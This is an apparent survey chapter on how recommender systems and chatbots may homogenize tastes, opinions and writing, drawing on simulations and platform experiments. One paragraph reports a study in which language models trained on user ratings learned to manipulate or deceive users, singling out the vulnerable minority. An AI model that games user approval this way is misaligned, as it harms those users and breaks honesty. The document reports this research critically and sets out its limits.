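The choice of reference points is also open to dispute. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, even random recommendations push interests to extremes, so a natural shift isn't necessarily healthy. Initial preferences are no better as a permanent standard, because a service would be penalized for introducing a listener to jazz even if the listener was glad of it. Carroll and colleagues accept, for the sake of caution, that their penalty will sometimes fall on harmless recommenders. Krueger and colleagues prefer a system with no incentive either to change people or to keep them the same, because people should remain free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

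A later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), generalizes this problem. Standard reinforcement learning scores each outcome with one fixed reward function. The paper instead uses a separate reward function for each state of a person's preferences, and lets the system's actions influence that state. The same recommendation can then score well under the preferences it creates and badly under those it replaced, as happened with the simulated users who scored 7.49 on one measure and −0.08 on another. The mathematics does not determine which of these preferences should count. The paper also shows that existing methods for aligning AI systems with human wishes may reward questionable influence when those wishes can change.

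### Language models trained on user feedback

The same incentive can arise when a company trains a chatbot on its users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, like thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when that earned better ratings. Unlike the recommender in Russell's mechanism, the chatbot gains approval within the conversation, so it doesn't need to make anyone's later choices more predictable. But the result extends the concern from systems that choose among existing items to systems that write the persuasive text themselves.

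Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Stray and colleagues had similarly suggested that small average effects of recommenders might conceal large effects on a few people. If 2% of a chatbot's users moved 30 points on a 100-point opinion scale and the others did not move, the average would move by only 0.6 points.

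## Simulations of systems retrained on the behaviour they shaped

In the models above, recommendations change what people want. A recommender can also make people's choices more alike without changing their tastes, because its operator keeps retraining it on choices it has already influenced. Researchers study this by simulating many rounds of recommending, choosing, recording and retraining. The system records what a user picked but not why. If she plays one album because it topped the list and another because she went looking for it, retraining treats both as equal evidence of her taste.

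### Homogenization without any change in taste

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users who each picked one item per step from a catalogue that grew by ten items a step. Every item had a fixed value to each user, who knew on average 98% of that value in advance. To choose, each user multiplied each item's known value by n^(−0.8), where n is the item's position in the user's list, and picked the item with the highest result. A user would therefore pick the tenth item over the first only if its known value was more than 6.3 times as high.

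People with similar tastes should choose similar things, so some overlap is healthy. To allow for this, Chaney and colleagues included an ideal recommender that ranked items by their true value to each user. They paired each user with the user the recommender treated as most similar, measured the pair's Jaccard overlap, and subtracted the same pair's overlap under the ideal recommender. The remainder is similarity that the users' tastes don't explain.

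When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, after 50 steps, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. When they retrained at every step from the tenth onwards, overlap rose above the ideal level under every recommender except one that recommended at random. It kept growing with each cycle, without a corresponding gain in value for users. Users who got the least value generally had the most excess overlap. Some of the difference between the two versions may come from longer exposure, because users followed recommendations for 90 steps in the retrained version and only 50 in the other. *T-RECS* (2021), a software tool for simulating recommenders, includes a rebuilt version of the experiment, which makes it easier for others to vary such details.

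Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from about a million real film ratings by 6,040 people and ran three recommenders through 20 rounds. Recommenders tend to favour films that are already popular, and a short calculation shows how the loop compounds this. If the data contain D ratings, and the K films that users pick in a round are more popular than the average film in the data by θ, the average popularity in the data rises by

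Kθ / (D + K)

With 1,000 ratings, 100 new picks and a θ of 22, the average rises by 2. The next round of recommendations starts from that higher average. In the simulation, the recommended films became more popular with each round, and the lists covered less of the catalogue.

The genres in men's and women's histories also converged, but women's histories changed more. Men had supplied 75% of the ratings, so films that men had rated were more likely to appear in everyone's recommendations. Women's histories moved towards the population's initial average, which mostly reflected men's histories. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the system's record of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. Their simulated users picked only from the recommendations, so the study has no run without a recommender for comparison.

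### The diversity paradox

Barlacchi and colleagues made this comparison by varying the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommender's list instead of choosing independently. They simulated rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 with eight recommenders, using the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. They trained and tested the recommenders on the first six months of real data, then ran the simulation for 24 months, retraining after each month. Each day, each simulated user made as many picks as the real person had made that day.

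They wanted to explain the diversity paradox, in which individuals' choices become more varied while the population's choices concentrate on fewer items. Fleder and Hosanagar had shown in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* that this can happen when a recommender leads each person to new products but leads similar people to the same ones. Suppose four listeners each play a single, different artist. All four then follow a recommendation and give half their plays to a fifth artist. Each listener now plays two artists instead of one. But the fifth artist gets half of all plays, when no artist had more than a quarter before, and the overlap between any two listeners has risen from 0 to 0.33.

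The table shows what Barlacchi and colleagues found. A higher Gini coefficient means less even consumption, and so less variety.

| Measure | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Gini, as adoption rises | Mostly a mild fall | Sharp fall |
| Collective Gini, as adoption rises | Generally rises, by up to a third | Changes little |
| Overlap between users, as adoption rises | More than doubles under three recommenders | Rises by 15% at most |
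| Individual Gini, over the 24 months | Rises at every adoption rate | Rises at every adoption rate |
| Overlap between users, over the 24 months | Rises markedly | Falls slightly |

The paradox is clearest in the Amazon data. Under a recommender called SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. Raising the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86%. These examples suggest that the "items" are product categories, so two customers who buy different brands of coffee would count as having bought the same item.

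Overlap more than doubled under three recommenders, SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2. These three also drew on by far the smallest part of the catalogue. In the initial accuracy test, before any simulated loop had begun, SpectralCF covered 1.7% of the Amazon items (about 25 of 1,448), DCN-V2 4.1% and BPR 7.5%, while each of the other five covered at least 39%. If everybody picks from nearly the same 25 items, their histories will overlap whatever their tastes are, even if retraining contributes very little.

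An earlier paper by the same team, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It tested seven recommenders on a larger sample of Amazon customers. Overlap between users rose by up to 110% under LightGCN, which recommended only the 20 most popular items. It fell by up to 33% under NeuMF, the most accurate of the seven, so an accurate recommender doesn't necessarily make its users more alike.

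The Last.fm results show that the paradox isn't inevitable either. A simple recommender called ItemKNN, which suggests items similar to those a user already has, made listening more varied for individuals and for the population, and niche artists gained new listeners. SpectralCF also made individual listening more even, but almost no artists gained new listeners. People were dividing their plays more evenly among artists they already knew, and a Gini coefficient doesn't show whether listening became more even for that reason or because people discovered new artists.

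### Whether the loop narrows individual choices

In the 2025 paper, the team concluded that the feedback loop increases individual diversity, because individual Gini coefficients at the end of the simulation were 11% to 35% lower at full adoption than at none. In February 2026, Barlacchi and colleagues revised this conclusion, arguing that the gain appears only in comparisons of adoption rates at a single moment and that the loop progressively narrows what people consume. In their simulations, the adoption rate mainly affected the initial variety of consumption, not its later decline.

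That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because variety also fell at an adoption rate of 0. The simulated users' habit of returning to past favourites could explain that fall, but not the fall at an adoption rate of 1, where users never chose independently. Every user's history gets longer in all the runs, whatever the adoption rate.

Longer histories can raise the individual Gini coefficient even when behaviour stays the same. For example, a shopper might alternate between coffee and something she has never bought before. After ten purchases she has bought coffee five times and five other items once each, which gives a coefficient of 0.33. After 100 purchases it is 0.48. The coefficient climbs quickly and then levels off just below 0.5. The Last.fm curves also rose quickly and then flattened, while the Amazon curves were almost straight.

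Some of the narrowing may still be real. Recommenders and simulated users both favour what somebody has chosen before, so variety could fall for different reasons at low and high adoption rates. Calculating the coefficient from each month's picks alone would remove the effect of longer histories. The recommender's contribution would then be the difference between the resulting curve and the curve for an adoption rate of 0.

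Even this difference would depend on how the simulated user chooses for herself. Besides past favourites, her options include currently popular items (40%) and items she has never tried (20%). Her score for each option is

V = c + G log(1 + s) + λ / (1 + s) + noise

where s is the item's popularity, G is her own Gini coefficient, c is her average number of picks, and λ sets the appeal of rare items. Since c is the same for every option, it has no effect on the choice. Nothing in the formula represents a liking for jazz over metal, so her personal taste enters only through the options taken from her history. The formula also makes popular items more attractive to her as her consumption becomes more uneven.

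The apparent benefit to individuals therefore means that the recommenders produced more even consumption than this particular rule did. Real people may explore more than the rule allows, and then the benefit could disappear. The increase in overlap on Amazon is more solid evidence because each person made the same number of picks at every adoption rate, so longer histories can't explain the higher overlap at full adoption.

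Newer simulations are designed to replace the artificial chooser. In *EchoTrace* (2026), a set fraction of each user's new activity comes from the recommendations, and the rest is a random sample of what the real person did in the same period. These independent choices come from real behaviour, but they can't respond to anything that happens in the simulation, and the platform's own recommender may already have influenced them. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses language models as the users and gives each one a persona and a memory. These agents can react to what they see, but any habits the language models share will make the simulated population more alike from the start.

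### The same loop with chatbots

Chatbots can form a similar loop when people write with a chatbot's help, their text enters the training data for the next version, and more people then write with that version. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models this loop for features of style. Differences between writers can almost disappear when everyone uses one shared model, but personalized models or writers' attachment to their own style can preserve them.

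Suppose that a group of writers all use the same chatbot. In each round, every writer moves 10% of the way from her own style to the chatbot's, and the company then retrains the chatbot to match the average writer. The differences between writers shrink by 10% a round, so less than a tenth remains after 22 rounds. If each writer also moves 10% of the way back towards her original style in each round, the differences settle at half their initial size. If each writer instead has a chatbot trained only on her own text, there is no common average to move towards.

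The number of models may also matter. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel, 2025) divided a fixed set of training data among different numbers of language models and retrained them on their own output ten times. Performance held up better when several models shared the data than when one model had all of it. These experiments simulated only the models, not people who read the output and change how they write.

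Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, apply the idea to beliefs. They predict that chatbots and their users will reinforce one another's views until the group settles on a false belief that new evidence can hardly shift. In their mathematical model, users and a chatbot estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy observations and hears the chatbot's estimate, which the chatbot forms from the users' estimates. She treats the chatbot as an independent source, although its estimate already includes hers, so she counts her evidence twice. The chatbot then picks up her inflated confidence and passes it on to every user.

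Let λ₁ be the weight that the chatbot gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as equally trustworthy. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group fails to reach the truth if

n λ₁ λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while evidence from people's own observations grows only in proportion to time, so new observations soon have almost no influence. With 100 users, setting both weights slightly above 0.1 is enough to cross the threshold.

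How easily this condition is met depends on how λ₁ changes as the number of users grows. If the chatbot averages its users' beliefs, λ₁ is 1/n and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves. The proof also shows only that the shared estimate will not settle exactly on the truth, so the error could be too small to matter.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played users. These agents started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted another copy of the model, which had access to the group's opinions. The prompts described this copy as an expert. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the opinion scale. One topic was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier.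 The agents began in two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly all held the same extreme view.

The group's opinions reached the "expert" in this simulation through its prompt, not through retraining. The prompts also told the agents to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, which left little room for moderate opinions. The convergence of opinions is therefore more informative than their extremity. But the agents may have converged partly because they were all the same model and received no new evidence from outside the group.

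To study real behaviour, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 ChatGPT conversations from 167,062 users of a free mirror site, collected over a year. They used language models to extract the concepts in these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with general topics near the root. A set of messages counts as diverse if the branches of two concepts drawn from it at random tend to meet only near the root. The main analysis covers concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop exists, the diversity of users' messages should start to fall faster when a new version of the model, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one.

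The main measure showed this pattern at all three version changes in the data. Other results were less consistent. Over the whole period, diversity on these topics fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between them, all six measures of diversity declined after version changes, but only two declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

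Besides having newer training data, a new version may also be better or worse at certain tasks, and people may change what they ask for. A version change without new human data would help to separate these explanations, but the study includes none. Users' messages are also a poor record of their beliefs. A student who spends a month on one ethics essay will mention fewer moral topics even if her views haven't changed. Qiu and colleagues write that they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and they propose randomized experiments.

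### From simulated users to real ones

*Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) argues that simulation is useful because researchers can create two worlds that differ in a single respect, which real platforms almost never allow. Chaney and colleagues used simulation this way. They fixed their users' tastes by design, so the extra overlap in what those users consumed must have come from the recommendations. This shows that people can consume more of the same things without their tastes becoming more alike.

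Simulations are much weaker evidence about how large such effects are in practice. On the same Amazon data, overlap more than doubled or fell by a third, depending on the recommender. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) attributes a wider version of this problem to researchers using very different methods and often describing them in too little detail for others to interpret or repeat the work. It recommends holding simulations to the same standards as experiments.

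The simulation could be checked fairly easily against real choices. Barlacchi and colleagues took the number of daily picks from real records, which also show what the same people bought or played during the 24 simulated months. If real customers' choices didn't become more uneven or more alike in the way the simulation predicts at any adoption rate, the simulated user would need revision. A good match would be harder to interpret, because the real customers were shopping on a site with its own recommender and nobody knows what they would have bought without it.

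## What studies of working recommenders found

A platform can randomly give its customers different recommenders and compare what they choose, a comparison that simulations lack. Few published experiments of this kind have measured variety, and their results differ. When a large retailer added recommendations to its website, purchases became more concentrated on popular kinds of product, but individual shoppers' choices did not clearly narrow. When Spotify personalized its podcast suggestions, each listener's choices narrowed, but listeners became less alike. At Netflix, improvements to the recommender moved viewing away from the biggest hits.

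### A better recommender at Netflix

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed a 60-day experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers, run between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other had the regular service, which engineers kept improving throughout the test.

The improvements increased total viewing and the share of plays that came from recommendations. Both recommendations and plays shifted from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, while the most obscure titles hardly gained. In many of the simulations, the opposite happened, and demand became concentrated on a few items.

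Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a simple model in which the recommender suggests a hit whenever it can't tell what a subscriber would like best. Suppose that 50 of 100 subscribers would most enjoy a hit, 30 a moderately popular film and 20 an obscure one. If the software recognizes half of the 30 and a tenth of the 20, it recommends the hit to 83 people, the moderately popular film to 15 and the obscure one to 2. An upgrade that raises those rates to 70% and 15% changes the numbers to 76, 21 and 3. The obscure film gains least because few people would like it best and because few have watched it, so the software has little data to learn from.

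Both groups already had a mature, personalized recommender, so the experiment shows the effect of improving one rather than introducing one. All the researchers worked at Netflix. The main results describe how viewing was spread across titles, not how varied each subscriber's viewing was. A subscriber who used to watch a mixture of hits could switch to watching only Danish crime dramas, which would spread total viewing over more titles but make her own viewing less varied.

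Another study of Netflix, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), estimates that if the service recommended titles at random, engagement would fall by 16% and the overall diversity of viewing would barely improve. Carroll and colleagues also used random recommendations as their baseline for natural preference shifts, so this is a rare estimate of how a real service compares with that baseline. But the estimate comes from a statistical model of viewers' choices. The researchers checked the model with a smaller randomized change to the recommendations, and did not give subscribers a random homepage. The estimate also covers only what people would watch, and does not measure whether their tastes would develop differently.

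### Concentrated sales at an online retailer

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports an experiment that one of North America's five largest retailers ran on its Canadian website for two weeks in August 2013. A tenth of visitors saw a panel of products that people who viewed the same item had also viewed, another tenth saw products that buyers of the item had also bought, and a comparison group saw no recommendations. The data cover 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products.

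Both panels concentrated purchases on fewer kinds of product, and the panel based on purchases had the larger effect. Lee and Hosanagar measured this with the collective Gini coefficient over narrow subcategories, such as speakers or desktop computers. The purchase-based panel raised the coefficient from 0.68 to 0.80 among products for homes and pets, but made no difference among clothes. Over the whole shop, the best-selling subcategory's share of purchases rose from 2.2% to 5.6%. Less popular products sold more than they did without recommendations, but lost market share because popular ones gained more.

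Individual shoppers showed no consistent change in variety. This is weak evidence that the panels had no effect on it, because most buyers bought only one item during the two weeks, and a single purchase can't become less varied. Lee and Hosanagar also calculated each person's Gini coefficient over everything the site sold, including subcategories the person never bought from. The average in every group was therefore about 0.998, which left little room for an effect to show.

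Lee and Hosanagar examined how purchases could become more concentrated overall without each customer's purchases becoming narrower. They linked two subcategories whenever the same customer had bought from both. The five top subcategories were each linked to an average of 52 others with the purchase-based panel and 36 without it. Customers were buying across more parts of the shop, but the panel was leading many of them to the same parts. This resembles the diversity paradox in the simulations. The findings are only indirect evidence that customers became more alike, because Lee and Hosanagar compared purchases across the shop and did not compare pairs of customers.

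### Narrower but less alike on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) compared people with one another. The experiment covered 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. From 18 April to 2 May 2019, every user saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each user's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular among users of the same age group, gender and country.

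Personalization increased podcast plays by 29%. Among people who played at least one podcast, the entropy of their listening across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime, was 11.5% lower in the personalized group. Personalization also led 36% more people to try a podcast, so this comparison is between two different sets of listeners. In a later version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues therefore looked at people who would have played a podcast with or without personalization, and estimated that it reduced the entropy of their listening by 11.3%.

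When the analysis includes all users, average entropy rose by 21% instead of falling. Someone who plays no podcasts has an entropy of zero, and personalization reduced the number of such people. A company could truthfully report the 21% as a gain in variety, even though the people who would have listened anyway played a narrower range of podcasts.

Holtz and colleagues also measured how far each listener's mix of categories was from the group's average. This distance was 6% greater with personalized recommendations, partly because of the narrowing. People who narrow towards different categories move away from the average, as Ana and Ben did when they settled on jazz and metal.

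The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because of how podcasts were labelled. A podcast could have several category labels, and one play of a podcast with four labels counted as a quarter of a play in each category. If the neural network tended to recommend podcasts with fewer labels, entropy would fall even if people's listening was no narrower. Holtz and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the decline came from this. They also cite an earlier experiment by Claussen and colleagues in which personalizing part of a website narrowed what individuals consumed, including in the sections that weren't personalized.

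### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Comparison | Each person's variety | The whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar: retailer, two weeks | Recommendations or none | No consistent change | Purchases concentrate on popular subcategories |
| Holtz and colleagues: Spotify, two weeks | Personalized or popular podcasts | Entropy falls by 11% | Listeners' mixes of categories move apart |
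| Aridor and colleagues: Netflix, 60 days | Improving or frozen recommender | Not a main result | Plays move from hits to moderately popular titles |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the experiments' different comparison groups. In Spotify's comparison group, everyone of the same age group, gender and country got the same list. Replacing a shared list with individual ones should make people less alike, even if both kinds of list make them more alike than no list. The retailer's comparison group had no list, so that experiment could detect an effect that the recommendations had on everyone who saw them.

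The software also differed. The retailer's panel based its suggestions mainly on the product a shopper was viewing. First-time visitors, who made up about half of all visitors, saw the same suggestions as each other when they opened the same page. Such a panel steers people who view the same product toward the same other products. Spotify's neural network based its suggestions on each person's music, so two people opening the same home page could see quite different podcasts.

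The recommender's age may matter too. The retailer used a standard method from 2001 with 60 days of data. Aridor and colleagues would expect a recommender with limited information about less popular products to fall back on popular ones, and a newer system with more data to concentrate demand less. That would explain why the retailer's results differ from those from Netflix, but shops and streaming services differ in so many other ways that the two experiments can't confirm it. A platform could test this by randomly giving its customers no recommendations, a list of popular items, an old recommender or a new one.

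Even on one platform, the effect may depend on the user. *Follow the guides* (2021) divides people on a music streaming service into four types by how they find music. Recommendations by software and by human editors could push the variety of their listening in opposite directions, depending strongly on the type of user. The average effect across all users could therefore be close to zero even if many users' listening changed.

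### What lasts after an experiment ends

Holtz and colleagues followed the Spotify users until mid-July 2019, about eleven weeks after the experiment. The differences between the groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. The researchers conclude that people went back to their usual listening once the personalized row was gone. But the amount of podcast content on the home page varied widely in those months, which makes the later comparison less certain.

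During the experiment, the personalized group also played a slightly less varied mix of podcasts from other parts of the app, such as search and their own libraries. Among people who used these routes, entropy was 3.3% lower in the personalized group. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may change what people look for on their own. People may also simply have discovered podcasts on the home page and returned to them through their libraries.

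A brief change in which videos viewers were shown had much longer effects on a platform whose software learned from the change. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a randomly chosen group. During the week of the campaign, the group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the platform removed the boost.

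Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been underestimating some users' interest in celebrities. It rarely showed them celebrity videos, so it had few reactions that could correct the estimate. The campaign supplied those reactions, and the recommender kept suggesting related videos afterwards. In the Spotify experiment, by contrast, the company set both lists in advance and did not update them in response to what people played.

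The platform's experiment is good evidence that the feedback loop from the simulations operates on a real service. But the lasting change may be in the software's record of the users rather than in the users, who may have liked celebrities all along. Variety was not the study's main outcome, so the study doesn't show whether the loop narrowed anyone's viewing. In this case, the loop seems to have corrected a feed that was too narrow in at least one respect.

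### Longer records and self-selection

Experiments lasting two weeks or two months do not show what happens over years. Records of ordinary use cover much longer periods, but the people in them chose how much to rely on recommendations.

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million paying users in July 2019. The researchers represented each song as a vector of 40 numbers, with similar vectors for songs that often share a playlist. They measured the variety of a user's listening by the average cosine between the vectors of the songs she played and the centre of all her listening. A lower score means more variety. A listener scores 1 if all her songs point in the same direction, and 0.71 if she divides her plays equally between two songs at right angles. Unlike entropy over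 individual songs, this score distinguishes a listener who divides her plays equally between two Beatles songs from one who does so between a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

Nearly everyone's listening was more varied when they chose the music themselves than when Spotify chose it. Anderson and colleagues also compared July 2018 with July 2019 and found that people whose listening had become more varied had moved towards their own playlists and away from music that Spotify chose. That music included playlists compiled by Spotify's editors as well as radio stations and personalized playlists, so the difference isn't purely an effect of algorithms.

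Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that recommendations narrowed anyone's taste. Ana, for example, might play an automatic jazz station while she cooks and search for other music when she feels adventurous. Her recommended listening would be narrower than the rest because of how she uses it. If she cooked less one year, she would use recommendations less and her total listening would become more varied, even though the recommendations had not affected her taste.

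Comparisons between people have a similar problem. In a hypothetical group of 100 listeners, half like one genre and half like four. If 40 of the single-genre listeners and 10 of the others rely heavily on recommendations, heavy users play 1.6 genres on average and light users play 3.4. Recommendations would seem to cut variety by more than half, although in this example they have no effect.

In the Spotify data, the variety of people's listening relative to one another was fairly stable from one year to the next, with a correlation of 0.56 between July 2018 and July 2019. The researchers ranked each listener against others who played a similar amount of music in the same month, so the ranks would have stayed the same if everyone had narrowed equally. The correlation therefore doesn't rule out a general narrowing or show that recommenders do little to change people.

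A study of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota, found that people who followed recommendations did better. The study used 17 years of data, according to Communications of the ACM. The researchers dropped each person's first 15 ratings and those from the following three months, then divided the rest into blocks of ten (Nguyen, 2014). They classed people who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks as followers, and people who had never taken any as ignorers. They compared films by content, using a detailed set of descriptive tags.

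Both groups rated a narrower range of films over time, but the range narrowed less for the followers. Nguyen suggests that people's range normally narrows as they develop preferences, and that recommendations can slow this. Without the ignorers as a comparison, the site's records would have shown the range of films it recommended and the range its users rated narrowing together, and it would have been easy to blame the recommendations for the change in users.

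Self-selection could have produced this result too. People who try a site's suggestions may be more curious than those who never do, and curious people might have kept a wider range anyway. The researchers compared the groups at the beginning and the end, which would show whether they started out different, but not whether one group was already set to narrow faster. The Spotify and MovieLens records therefore suggest opposite effects, and in both cases the kind of person who uses recommendations could explain some or all of the difference.

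*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people listen to a larger set of music after they start using Spotify. Larger sets overlap more by chance. If two people each pick 10 artists at random from 100, they will share one on average, for a Jaccard overlap of about 0.05. If each picks 20, they will share four on average, for an overlap of about 0.11. After adjusting for this, the study found that adopting Spotify made people's listening less alike, and that the effect grew over time and was stronger for heavy users. The study measured the effect of the whole service, including a huge catalogue with no charge per song, so recommendations may have contributed only part of the change.

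### Ratings that move towards the prediction

Some services show users a predicted rating for an item, which can affect the rating they then give it. Cosley, Lam and colleagues tested this on MovieLens in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003). They asked people to re-rate films and showed a predicted rating beside each one, deliberately making some predictions too high or too low. People's new ratings tended to move towards the prediction shown. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found a similar effect in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), where people rated television programmes and jokes immediately after experiencing them.

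This makes users look more predictable than they are. Suppose a service predicts that Ana will give an album four stars, when she would otherwise have given it three. After seeing the prediction, she gives it three and a half. The service records an error of half a star instead of a full one, and trains its next version on a rating it influenced. Ana may have enjoyed the album exactly as much as she would have without the prediction. To find out, the service could hide its prediction until after she had rated the album, or ask her again some weeks later without showing a number.

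### Political feeds and opinions

Researchers have also tested whether changing what people see on social media alters their politics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues showed one group of Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order, instead of the order chosen by the platform's software, for three months around the 2020 US election. That group spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but the researchers detected no significant change in political polarization. In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues tested video recommendations using real YouTube videos on a site built for the study, and likewise reported that short-term changes had limited effects on political attitudes.

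In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) had people use the algorithmic and chronological feeds on X, formerly Twitter, for a week. Behaviour changed more than attitudes did. The study measured attitudes to the platform and to the information people found there, so we can infer little about political opinions from this result.

Feeds can change political feelings within a short experiment if the change in content is specific enough. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a browser extension that reordered posts on X by how much hostility towards political opponents they contained. The reordering altered affective polarization, which is how warmly or coldly people feel about the other party. Switching between an algorithmic and a chronological feed is a less specific change, because it alters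 many things about the content at once, and some of their effects may cancel out.

Three months is also short compared with the years many people have spent on these platforms. If a feed moved someone's opinion by one point a year on a 100-point scale, the shift would be ten points after ten years but only a quarter of a point after three months, which would be very hard to detect. Most participants had already used algorithmic feeds for years when the experiments began. Removing such a feed for a few weeks tests whether its effects wear off quickly, but effects the feed caused may last longer than that. The participants' friends and the publishers they followed also kept posting for an audience with algorithmic feeds.

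This reply weakens the case that feeds have no effect on opinions, but it is not evidence that they have one. The three-month experiment still makes a large, rapid effect on the average user unlikely, though feeds could have a slow effect, or a large effect on a small minority.

### The missing measurement of predictability

None of these studies tested whether people's next choices had become easier to guess. They measured how varied the choices were, how far demand concentrated on popular items, or what people thought. The nearest substitute is the entropy of podcast listening in the Spotify experiment, which fell, suggesting that the category of a listener's next podcast would be easier to guess. But the calculation used only each category's share and ignored the order of plays. The data also covered only two weeks, and the listeners had no earlier podcast plays on Spotify, so the record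 is too short to establish their habits.

The Netflix experiment also comes close to measuring predictability. Each title on the homepage is in effect a guess about what the subscriber will watch, and a larger share of plays came from the homepage under the improved recommender. That doesn't mean subscribers had become more predictable, because the software was better at guessing. Recommending a title also makes a user more likely to watch it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates that it triples the chance for an average user. A recommender can therefore raise its hit rate by displaying its guesses, whether or not anyone's habits have changed.

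## How similar language models' suggestions are to one another

The online retailer's panels led different customers to the same products. A chatbot could have a similar effect on people who never meet. It draws each answer from a probability distribution, so if the distribution for a question is narrow, most people who ask it will get much the same answer.

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask a chatbot for a metaphor about time, and it compares time to a river in 80% of its answers. Both will get a river 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Using different chatbots won't make their answers more varied if those chatbots also favour the river. With five equally popular chatbots that each favour a different image, the chance that Ana and Ben get the same favourite falls to about 13%. The effect on a population therefore depends on how similar different models' answers are, as well as how often each model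 repeats itself.

### Creativity tests

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 language models of the 2024 generation, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and several versions of Llama 3. In one test, participants list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. In another, they start from a given word and write a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the last. In the third, they list ten words that are as unrelated to one another as possible. PNAS Nexus published the study in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*.

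The researchers scored originality by distance in meaning, for example between an object and a proposed use for it. They then embedded each complete answer and measured the distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between answers from different people, and between answers from seven models, each from a different company. The table gives averages from the 2025 version.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
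|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were slightly more original than people's on two tests and less original on the third, the chain of words. On all three tests, the models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were. Five Llama models, all made by Meta, differed from one another about as much as the models from the seven companies did, with average distances on the uses test of 0.441 and 0.445 respectively. A user who switched to another company's chatbot in 2024 would have gained hardly any variety.

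Part of the gap between people and models comes from the format of their answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, so that shared phrasing could not make answers look alike, the gap halved from 0.28 to 0.14, which is still large by the usual standards of psychology.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study challenges belief that AI can't handle creative tasks* (2024) seems more favourable to the models. It reports that ten answers from one language model are collectively as creative as those of eight to ten people, and that matching each additional person takes two more answers. Both findings can be true, because someone who asks a model ten times may get as much creativity as a small group would offer, while people who each take the first answer still end up with similar ones.

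### Questions from real users

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied questions that people had asked ChatGPT. They took 26,070 open-ended questions, meaning questions with many good answers, from the WildChat conversations and called the collection Infinity-Chat. They then collected 50 answers to each of 100 questions from 25 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen models from January 2025.

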